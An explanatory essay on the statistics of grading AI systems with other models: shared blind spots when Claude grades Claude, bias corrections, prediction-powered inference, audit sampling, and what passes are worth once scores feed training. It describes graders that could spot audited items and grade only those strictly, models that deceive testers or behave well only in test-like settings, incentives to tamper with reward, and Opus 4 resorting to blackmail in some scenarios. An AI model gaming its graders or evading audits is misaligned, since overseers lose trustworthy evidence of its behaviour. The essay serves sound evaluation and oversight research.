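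Khullar and colleagues point out that moving the action to a fresh conversation before grading it is an easy fix. They note that their tasks were simple and short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. Their result doesn't depend on the model having any plan to protect itself, so a grader can grade its own actions leniently even if a search for hidden goals correctly finds none.

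### Two graders with the same blind spot

Grading in a fresh conversation doesn't remove a blind spot that the grader shares with the evaluated system. A second grader will catch more of what the first missed if the two make different mistakes.

Suppose each grader misses a share p of bad outputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Both then miss a share

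p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each grader misses p = 20% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%, more than three times as many. Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the first grader misses 200, and the table shows what happens to those 200.

| Correlation of misses | Caught by the second grader | Missed by both |
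|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 112 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 136 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

Adding more graders of the same kind may not help. A correlation of 0.6 would arise if every model in the family missed the same 13% of bad outputs and each grader independently missed 8% of the rest. A third grader would then reduce the share of bad outputs missed by all graders from 13.6% to 13.1%, and adding more could never reduce it below 13%.

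Agreement between graders is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose 10% of all outputs are bad and the graders never reject a good one. After one grader passes an output, the chance that it is bad falls to 2.2%. A second pass from an independent grader lowers this to 0.4%, but a second pass from a grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first grader's lowers it only to 1.5%.

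The 0.6 is an assumption, and the true value will differ between tasks and between pairs of models. Evaluators can't estimate it from how often two graders agree, because graders also agree when both are right. To measure it, they need outputs they already know are bad. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) discusses this concern for oversight in general.

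The correlation is probably substantial among closely related models because their training is so similar. In the Hugging Face investigation, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent made a colleague's misleading account worse, which fits this expectation, although one case can't establish a rate.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

One criticism of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 is that most of its graders were close relatives of the model. Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor, summarised transcripts from Opus 4.8's training so that reviewers could look for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The roughly 2,600 automated audit sessions relied on Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7.

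Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but played the problem down after testing whether the grader gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. That test measures favouritism triggered by a label, which Khullar and colleagues found to be weak even in models that graded their own actions leniently. It can't detect blind spots the grader shares with the model it grades, because the grader would miss the same faults whatever the label.

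The use of summaries is probably the weakest point. If Opus 4.7 leaves a worrying passage out of a summary, even an independent reader of that summary cannot notice it. Suppose Opus 4.7 misses 20% of such passages, and a second Claude model that rereads the full transcripts also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses. Together they would still miss 13.6%.

Favouritism is a less convincing explanation for the good results. Opus 4.8 scored higher than other Claude models on 8 of the 15 measures of adherence to the constitution. If Opus 4.7 also scored its own transcripts, a preference for its own outputs would have helped Opus 4.7 and made Opus 4.8 look worse. A blind spot that the two models share could still have raised both scores.

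The assessment also had outside graders and readers. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran their own tests, although on fewer scenarios. A related model can also find a real gap, as Mythos Preview did when it reviewed a near-final draft of the assessment and objected that no evaluation tested whether the model was gaming its training. Still, several favourable verdicts from Claude models count for much less than the same number of independent verdicts would, though this doesn't show that any score was wrong.

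In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of self-grading, the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work.

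Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and 26% was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. None was at AL5.

Distinguishing "close direction" from "supervision" takes judgement, and small errors matter because so much work lies just below that boundary. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the rating model mistakes one AL3 task in ten for AL4 but never makes the opposite mistake. A true AL4 share of about 19% would then appear as 26%. If the model instead mistakes one AL4 task in ten for AL3, a reported 26% would mean a true share of about 29%. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, but nothing published so far establishes whether its ratings are too high or too low.

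The increase is better supported than the level, because it is harder to explain by rating error. If the same model rated both months by the same rules and from comparable records, and much of February's work was already at AL3, a tendency to rate AL3 tasks too high would have produced more than 1% in February too. Outsiders could check the increase by rating a random sample of the same tasks from both months. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have, which might make such a check possible.

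Mint also reports that Anthropic's software for monitoring its agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. If Claude models do most of this filtering, any blind spot they share with the agents would keep the affected transcripts from reaching a person.

### What another developer's model changes

A grader from a different developer didn't write the outputs and was trained differently, so it can't be rating its own last action and is less likely to find the outputs unusually familiar. Its mistakes should also overlap less with the evaluated system's. In the earlier example, reducing the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut the bad outputs that both graders miss from 136 to 88 per 1,000.

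In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote 3,000 replies in simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored every reply from 0 to 5, so each judge also graded its own developer's model.

Gemini gave Google's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this 0.99 difference a self-preference premium. The GPT and Claude judges scored their own developers' replies about 0.12 lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman read as mild self-criticism.

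However, Gemini was the most lenient judge overall, with an average score of 4.56, and Claude the strictest, with 3.67. A fairer comparison measures how much more generously each judge scored its own family's replies than everyone else's, relative to the other two judges. The published averages imply a difference of about 0.4 for Gemini, −0.1 for GPT and 0.8 for Claude, the largest of the three even though Claude had appeared to criticise itself.

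Even this correction is incomplete. If Claude's replies were very good, all the judges would score them near the top of the scale, and a strict judge's scores would differ little from the others'. Without a reliable measure of quality, nobody can say how much of the 0.8 is favouritism.

The judges also differed in which dangers they flagged. Among replies to people in crisis, Claude marked 30.8% as failures and Gemini 9.7%. GPT marked 28.6% of replies as failing to keep appropriate boundaries, and Gemini 5.4%. Averaging the judges' scores, a common remedy for bias, can hide such warnings. If two judges give a reply 2 and the third gives it 5, the average is 3, and the reply passes any test that fails only scores below 3. Sending a reply to a person whenever any judge fails it would preserve the warning but cause more false alarms.

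Some errors may be common to every developer's models. In Keeman and Keeman's test, the judges agreed least about empathy and tended to give high scores to warm replies with little substance. Keeman and Keeman suspect that training on human approval has taught all the judges to reward agreeable language. Their evidence is limited because they compared the judges with only one psychologist, who helped design the test. Their company also offers its own grading model as the solution. But developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text, so their models probably share some mistakes.

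Using a grader from another developer also doesn't make the grading task easier. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often voted for wrong answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. An Anthropic model and a Google model may both lack the knowledge to spot a flaw in a long proof. A developer can also try several outside graders and report only the results from the most lenient one.

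## How many independent labels repair a biased grader

A biased grader can still yield an accurate pass rate if someone knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of outputs that are truly good, s the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and f the false pass rate, the share of bad outputs that it passes. The reported pass rate is then

reported = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

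p = (reported − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a model grades a coding system's repair reports and passes 92% of them. It passes 98% of the good reports and 60% of the bad ones. The share of reports that are actually good is then (0.92 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. Out of 1,000 reports, about 842 are good and 158 are bad. The grader passes about 825 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, 920 in all. About 16% of the reports are bad, twice the 8% that the grader failed.

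Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for screening tests that sometimes give the wrong result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows that the bias can go either way. A grader overstates the pass rate when the true rate p is below f / (1 − s + f) and understates it when p is above that threshold. In the example the threshold is about 97%, so this grader overstates the pass rate of almost every system.

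The correction is only as accurate as the values of s and f. If the evaluator knows only that f lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 88% down to 79%, and grading more reports wouldn't narrow that range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimation and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

The result also becomes less stable as f approaches s, because the formula divides by s − f. If the two are equal, the reported rate equals s whatever the system does, so the score doesn't measure quality. A system that marks its answers by checking whether it would give them again comes close to this, because it passes its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

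### Error rates borrowed from another model

Reusing old values of s and f for a new model saves labelling more outputs, but it can make a worse model look better. Suppose a developer measured f = 0.60 on an old system, whose true pass rate is 84%. A new system has a true pass rate of only 80%, but its bad reports are more convincing and the grader passes 75% of them. The reported rate is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 93.4%. Correcting it with the old f gives 88%, so the new system appears four points better than the old one when it is four points worse.

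In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The problem was much less severe on the mathematics questions.

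A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also separated good from bad biology answers less well when Gemma wrote them than when Qwen did (0.18 against 0.53). Mistral's grader showed the same pattern, so the cause is more likely to be something about Gemma's answers than the grader and the answers coming from the same model family.

Fiedler also simulated two models whose true pass rates differed by five points. When s − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference than making no correction. He recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates, which requires many of the labels that sharing would save.

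### Combining many grades with a few labels

If people have to label some of the new system's outputs anyway, they can use the labels to correct the average grade directly, without working out s and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this, based on a method that survey statisticians already used. Write g for a grade and y for an independent label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N outputs that have only a grade and n that have both,

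estimate = (average of g over the N outputs) − (average of g − y over the n outputs).

Suppose the grader passes 92% of 10,000 reports, and people label another 100 reports chosen at random. They find that the grader passed 10 bad reports and rejected 2 good ones. Its pass rate on those 100 was therefore 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the pass rate is 92% − 8% = 84%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. A better grader makes it more precise, because the variance is

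Var(g)/N + Var(g − y)/n.

The first term soon becomes negligible, since Var(g) is only 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074 before dividing by 10,000. For the second term, g − y is +1 when the grader passes a bad output, which happens with probability 0.158 × 0.60 = 0.095. It is −1 when the grader rejects a good one, which happens with probability 0.842 × 0.02 = 0.017. The average of g − y is 0.078, so its variance is 0.095 + 0.017 − 0.078² = 0.106. Without the grader, each label has a variance of 0.842 × 0.158 = 0.133. Since 0.133 / 0.106 is about 1.26, 100 labels with unlimited grades give an estimate as precise as about 126 labels alone.

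A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix that by adding a weight λ:

estimate = (average label) + λ × (average grade on the N outputs − average grade on the n outputs).

Suppose the grader passed 94% of the labelled reports but 92% of the rest. The labelled reports then seem slightly better than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate by λ × 2 percentage points. The formula ignores the grader when λ = 0 and is the original method when λ = 1. With unlimited grades, the best λ is the covariance of g and y divided by the variance of g, which here is 0.0505 / 0.0736 = 0.69.

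The tuned version multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between grades and labels. In the example, r² = 0.0505² / (0.0736 × 0.133) = 0.26, so 100 labels are worth up to about 135 labels used without the grader. If the grader passed only 10% of bad outputs instead of 60%, they would be worth up to about 435.

The older correction does much worse when the evaluator has to estimate s and f from the same 100 labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the correction's variance is always larger than that of prediction-powered inference in large samples. By the paper's formula, the correction with 100 labels is only as precise in the example as 35 labels used alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader. Only about 16 of the 100 labelled reports are bad, so the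 estimate of f has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

The table assumes unlimited grades and gives 95% margins of error.

| Method | Worth of 100 labels | Margin with 100 labels | Labels needed for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100 | 7.1 points | about 570 |
| Correction with s and f estimated from the labels | 35 | 12.0 points | about 1,610 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 126 | 6.4 points | about 450 |
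| Tuned version | 135 | 6.1 points | about 420 |

An evaluator can calculate how many labels a study needs before hiring anyone to produce them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for studies that already have a pool of model grades, and warns that planners who treat those grades as true labels will collect too few labels.

One advantage of the older correction, shown by Lee and colleagues, is that it still works when the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the test, provided that s and f are the same in both. An evaluator could label 50 good and 50 bad reports from an earlier test. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased answer with those labels, because it needs a random sample of the outputs being tested. But assuming that s and f stay the same is risky, given Fiedler's biology result.

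### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can cut the number of independent labels by more than half. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Grades and labels are both pass or fail.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample, and the evaluator knows nothing about the grader's error rates except what the sample reveals.
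- The method gives the right answer on average and uses only the grades and labels, not the content of the outputs.
- The grader is right on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the system gets right.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that no such estimate is more precise than the one from the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. Grades can therefore multiply the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²). They then search every combination of error rates that the last assumption allows and find that r² never exceeds one half.

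To see where the half comes from, suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 outputs right. A grader that is no more accurate makes at least 10 mistakes, as many as there are bad outputs. The most useful grader of this kind rejects all 10 bad outputs and, by mistake, 10 good ones. Everything it passes is good, but a rejected output is as likely to be good as bad, so people still have to check those. Without the grades, the labels have a variance of 0.0099. With them, the variance is 0.25 among the 20 rejected outputs and zero among the rest, which averages to 0.005. That is about half the original variance, so the evaluator needs about half as many labels.

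The limit is two for a nearly perfect system. The proof implies a tighter limit of 2p, where p is the system's true pass rate, so at a pass rate of 84% the labels can be worth at most 1.68 times as much.

The theorem doesn't cover the grader in the repair example, because that grader is wrong on 11% of reports while the system fails on 16%. For a grader whose error rate is a fraction ε of the system's failure rate, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of 2/ε on the gain, which is 2.8 here. The actual gain is only 1.35, because most of the grader's mistakes are bad reports that it passes.

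High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee any gain either. If a system passes 95% of the time and a grader passes a random 95% of outputs without reading them, the grader agrees with the human labels on 90.5% of outputs. Its average score is correct, but its individual grades are unrelated to the labels.

The problem can be worse when the evaluated system correctly answers every question the grader does, and more. If questions have two possible answers, the grader marks each of those extra correct answers wrong. It then ranks a set of such systems in exactly the reverse of their true order, and its grades make each independent label worth at most 12.5% more.

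Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. With pass-or-fail grades, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the day graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50%. Newer models have since far surpassed those graders, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the system it grades, and that comparison is no more favorable to the grader now. A developer's newest system is often the strongest model it has. If marking the work is as hard as doing it, neither an older model nor the system itself is likely to be accurate enough to push the gain above two. The developer would then still need at least 285 labels, compared with 570 without the grader.

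### Ways round the limit

Changing the formula won't help under the same assumptions. Chen and colleagues used a different branch of statistics and found that, for pass-or-fail labels, the best achievable estimate is equivalent to the tuned version in large samples.

Grading with probabilities instead of a pass or fail helps a little. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to an answer, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger. Dividing the test by subject could also help if the grader is better than the system in some subjects, but when GPT-4 graded a stronger Claude model, the gain stayed below two in all 57 subjects of MMLU.

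Outside knowledge of the grader's mistakes can help much more. If an evaluator knew s and f exactly, unlimited grades would give the true pass rate without any new labels. But that knowledge has to come from earlier labels, and the evaluator has to assume that s and f are the same for the new system's outputs as for the old ones.

Some questions need fewer labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a test of whether an updated model is worse than its predecessor. Where both versions give the same answer, the update can't have made the model better or worse on that item, so nobody has to label it. If the versions differ on a tenth of the items, the number of labels needed falls about tenfold. This works well for short answers, but two written reports will nearly always differ in some way, which leaves few items to skip. The method also doesn't measure how good either version is.

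Finally, the limit doesn't apply where grading a task is much easier than doing it. Someone with the logs of a repair session may be able to tell at a glance that the tests never ran, even if they couldn't have fixed the bug. Much safety testing may be like this, and if so, a weaker grader could save far more than half of the labels. Evaluators would have to use labels to measure this for each kind of test.

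### What makes an audit sample valid

These figures all assume the labelled outputs are a fair sample. If the evaluated system chose which 100 reports people check, and picked only ones it had graded correctly, the labellers would find no errors, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 92%. Someone other than the system therefore has to draw the sample at random, as with the test items.

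A random draw can still give a biased estimate if labellers skip the hard cases. Suppose they skip 5 of the 10 bad reports that the grader passed, because they can't work out what happened. Among the 95 remaining reports, the grader passed 5 bad ones and rejected 2 good ones. The correction shrinks from 8 points to 3, and the estimate rises from 84% to 89%. As with crashed runs, the evaluator can report both extremes.

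The chance of selection can vary between outputs. An evaluator could check half of the outputs that look suspicious and a twentieth of the others, then weight those labels by 2 and 20 respectively to compensate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* shows that even a hostile model can be allowed to flag the suspicious outputs. Bad flags waste labels but don't invalidate the result, provided that every output that may need a label keeps some minimum chance of selection and the evaluator decides whether to label it before anyone sees the label. The model must still have no access to the random draw.

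The labels also have to be correct. If the people who supply them pass 20% of the bad reports, the estimate settles at about 87% instead of 84%, and more labels only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. In the extreme case, where a copy of the grader supplies the labels, they match every grade and the correction is zero again.

Milder versions of this occur. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of graders for coding agents, human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper notes, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. The agents and graders also all came from one model family, so the results don't show how many errors the labels and grades shared. Labellers who see the grade before they decide may similarly pick up its errors, so an evaluator should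 hide it from them.

Finally, the grader has to behave the same way on audited reports as on the rest. If it could identify which reports people would check, it could grade those strictly and pass everything else, and the labellers would again find nothing to correct. The evaluator can prevent this by collecting and locking all the grades before drawing the sample. This precaution fails if the grader can predict which reports are eligible for audit, for example because people never audit reports over a certain length.

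Locking the grades also prevents a more innocent mistake. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same labelled data is used to both train and correct a predictor, its errors look too small and the margins of error come out too narrow. A developer who uses the audit labels to improve its grader therefore needs new labels to measure the improved grader.

### When experts disagree or cannot judge

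Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on each label or have a rule for settling disagreements. The choice of rule can matter more than the grader's bias. Suppose 70% of a system's answers would pass with every expert, and each of the remaining 30% would pass with 60% of experts. If one randomly chosen expert labels each answer, the expected pass rate is 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 88%. If a large panel decides each answer by majority vote, it is 100%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the average expert's pass rate and the second is the share of answers that most experts would pass.

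*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company, Forum AI, settles disagreements between experts. The experts label AI news reports according to written standards, and a senior expert resolves most disagreements. When reasonable people disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The vote produces a definite label but hides how contested the answer was. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly high, but the company sells such evaluations, and it had refined the standards until people could apply them consistently.

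The result also depends on who the experts are. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. The margins in the table account for chance in which outputs people labelled but not in which experts labelled them, so an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond one panel needs to draw experts at random as well.

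Adding more experts won't help if they can't judge the outputs. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time, and experts wrongly reject 4% of its good outputs and miss half of its bad ones. They would report a failure rate of 4.9%, and four in five of their rejections would be wrong. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to any imperfect source of labels, including crowdworkers. Experts who are less accurate than the system are therefore another biased grader, and correcting them would require better labels than anyone has.

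### Outputs that a program can check

One reply is that some outputs don't need a human verdict. A program that checks formal proofs practically never passes an invalid one, so its grades for validity need no correction.

People still have to confirm that each proof proves the right statement, but reading a statement takes far less time than checking a long proof. If an outsider draws 300 accepted proofs at random and finds no wrong statements, it is likely that fewer than about 1% of all accepted proofs prove the wrong statement.

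Other graders fall between a program and a reader. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys graders that reach a verdict through explicit checks, instead of only reading the output and any context supplied. An agent that runs a repaired program will probably pass fewer broken repairs than a model that reads the report. But a model still decides what to run and how to interpret the result, so f can be well above zero and evaluators have to measure it.

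The way an item was made can also supply a label. In the bug-repair test, some bugs are impossible to fix with the tools provided, so any claim to have fixed one is false. An outsider can use these false claims to measure f without consulting an expert, as long as the evaluated system didn't write the bugs. The resulting f applies only to claims about impossible bugs, because a grader may catch most of those and still pass many reports of repairs that only partly work.

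## When the scores feed back into training

The corrections for a biased grader rely on labels for the system's current outputs, and training can make old labels misleading. When a developer uses a grader as a reward model, the model in training writes several outputs for each task and the grader scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. If the same grader, or a similar one, then evaluates the finished model, the score will probably have risen whether or not the model has improved as the developer wanted.

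In the coding system from the last section, about 84% of reports were good, and the grader passed 92% of all reports, including 60% of the bad ones. A bad report earns a reward only if the grader passes it, so training reinforces the bad reports that the grader mistakes for good ones. If the share of good reports stays at 84% after training but the grader now passes 90% of the bad ones, the reported pass rate rises to about 97%. Correcting that rate with the old error rates would still give about 97%, although only 84% of the reports are good.

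### Graders that the system can influence

In self-rewarding training, a model's scores for its own responses serve as its rewards. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta described the method in 2024, using Llama 2 70B. The model wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them out of five, and training made the best-scoring response more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely. The new version then wrote and scored the responses for the next round, so the grader changed along with the model. GPT-4, used as a separate grader, also judged the later versions better, so the improvement wasn't limited to the model's own scores. But if the model mistakes a wrong answer for a right one and rewards it, the next version will be more likely to give that answer.

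Llama 2 is long out of date, but model feedback has since become an ordinary part of training, including that of Opus 4.6.

Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind have used causal diagrams to work out when a system has an incentive to influence how its reward is calculated. Such a diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for the reward and nodes for the variables in between, with arrows from causes to effects. The system can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a path leads from the decision to the reward through X:

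decision → X → reward.

If the developer freezes the reward model that grades the system, the system's outputs affect its reward but not the grader. The system then has an incentive to write whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, but no incentive to change the grader. If the system can edit the scoring code, or if its outputs become training data for the next grader, it can also affect its reward by changing the grader.

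Self-rewarding training falls between these cases. Within a round, a fixed version of the model does the scoring, so a response can't change the grader that scores it, but it can influence the grader used in the next round. This gives the system an incentive to influence the grader only if it is optimising for rewards in later rounds. As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose having a system judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. The diagrams show which behaviour would increase reward for a system that maximises it, but not whether a trained model has learned to pursue that behaviour.

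### What a pass is worth after training

Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 checkpoints are sound, meaning they would behave in real use as the developer intends. Sound checkpoints pass the safety suite 95% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. Then 95 sound checkpoints and 180 unsound ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a checkpoint is sound from 10% to 95/275, or about 35%.

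Now suppose the developer trains every checkpoint against the suite, which raises the pass rate of the unsound ones to 90% without making any of them sound. A checkpoint that passes then has only a 10.5% chance of being sound, barely more than before the test.

Training may also make some unsound checkpoints sound, as the developer hopes. The last row of the table shows the case where it does this for 500 of the 900.

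| Use of the suite | Sound checkpoints that pass | Unsound checkpoints that pass | Chance that a passing checkpoint is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 35% |
| Training, with no real repairs | 95 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10.5% |
| Training, with 500 real repairs | 570 of 600 | 360 of 400 | 61% |

In the last row, 60% of the checkpoints are sound before anyone looks at the results, and a pass raises the probability that a checkpoint is sound by only about one percentage point. The developer can be fairly confident that a passing checkpoint is sound, but only because of the assumption about repairs. The suite can't confirm that assumption, because more than 90% of the checkpoints pass whether or not the training repaired anything.

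A developer can weaken the evidence in a similar way without training on the suite. Suppose it makes ten variants of one model, either all sound or all unsound, and releases the first that passes. If each unsound variant independently has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten unsound variants will pass. A pass then raises the chance of soundness only from 10% to about 11%. This selection does no such harm if each variant independently has a 10% chance of being sound, because the first to pass still has a 35% chance of being sound.

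One critic raised this problem after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. The critic inferred that Anthropic would keep training until the model passed enough of the tests and then release it. The critic argued that a model released that way is bound to pass, even if it is deceiving its testers or has learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, but did not test the released version. The critic wanted Anthropic to hold back some tests and run them only on the final checkpoint.

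Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied that the description fitted only mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. Most of the assessment was a search for inputs that made the model misbehave, and unlike a fixed list of questions, a search can adapt as the model changes. The company had also avoided training against the test for some behaviours. For example, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in some scenarios. The team didn't understand why, so it chose not to train on similar examples, which it considered too narrow a fix. One employee conceded that the problem remains "one level up", because a developer could still keep training until its best search finds nothing.

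Another employee said the team gave less weight to tests that had already informed training, although it had not saved any test for the end. The employee also argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some stage of its development, and the team had tested early snapshots.

These replies amount to a claim that the pass rate for unsound models had risen less than the critic feared. The point about early snapshots is good, because the results of testing a snapshot before anyone has trained against them haven't been weakened as evidence. But they don't cover deception that develops later in training.

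The employees also stressed that the assessment was not meant to prove the model safe. The main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it has weakened as models have improved, so the case for releasing a model now has to rely more on tests of its behaviour.

### When a search engine contains its own judge

Search engine researchers have measured how far a grader's scores drift from human judgement once the grader becomes part of the system it grades. Umbrela uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) compared its scores with scores based on human judgements for the top 60 search systems in a 2024 competition. The two methods disagreed about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs.

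The researchers then reordered each system's results by Umbrela's grades, as a developer might do to improve a product. The results improved according to human judgements, but Umbrela became much less reliable for comparing systems. Its ranking now differed from the human one on 18% of pairs of systems. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, which suggests almost perfect search results, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

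This case is extreme because the systems received the same grades that later served as the answer key. A milder version had already occurred in the competition, where one entry that included a model grader scored 0.81 under Umbrela's grades and 0.63 under human grades.

No model was trained in this experiment, so the grader only has to influence the system's design for the problem to arise. A developer could reasonably use Umbrela to improve its search engine, but would then need another way to measure the improvement.

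### Automated researchers and the tests they could not optimise

AI agents can now run this whole loop, choosing how to train a model and trying again after each score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported assigning agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with the user, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

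For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if a method leaves any benchmark unimproved. They saw the scores but never the test questions, and the winning method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would still look about 5 points better than it was.

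The study also uses these scores to compare the agents with people. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The table separates the scores that the agents could optimise from those they couldn't.

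| Score | Did the agents optimise it? | Did it help choose the reported method? |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out benchmark, for the method ranked first on the main benchmarks | No | No |
| Held-out benchmark, for the method taken on to further tests | No | Yes |
| Petri audits of the small models | No | No |
| Petri audits in later runs on larger models | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence therefore comes from the second and fourth rows. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. In the Petri audits, the chosen method beat it for almost every fault and conversation length. The agents had clearly done more than fit their benchmarks. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one.

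The held-out tests were fairly close to the main ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests of the same underlying fault in new settings, and for some faults they split a single benchmark in two. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it may have shared blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the training. The check for lost abilities would usually catch only drops of more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases suggests a real loss.

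In the run closest to a developer's own practice, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on Petri. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The true gap is probably wider than 7 points, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri and 65% was the highest score it found. The researchers, however, rejected any solution that increased evaluation awareness, which blocks one way of raising the score without improving the model.

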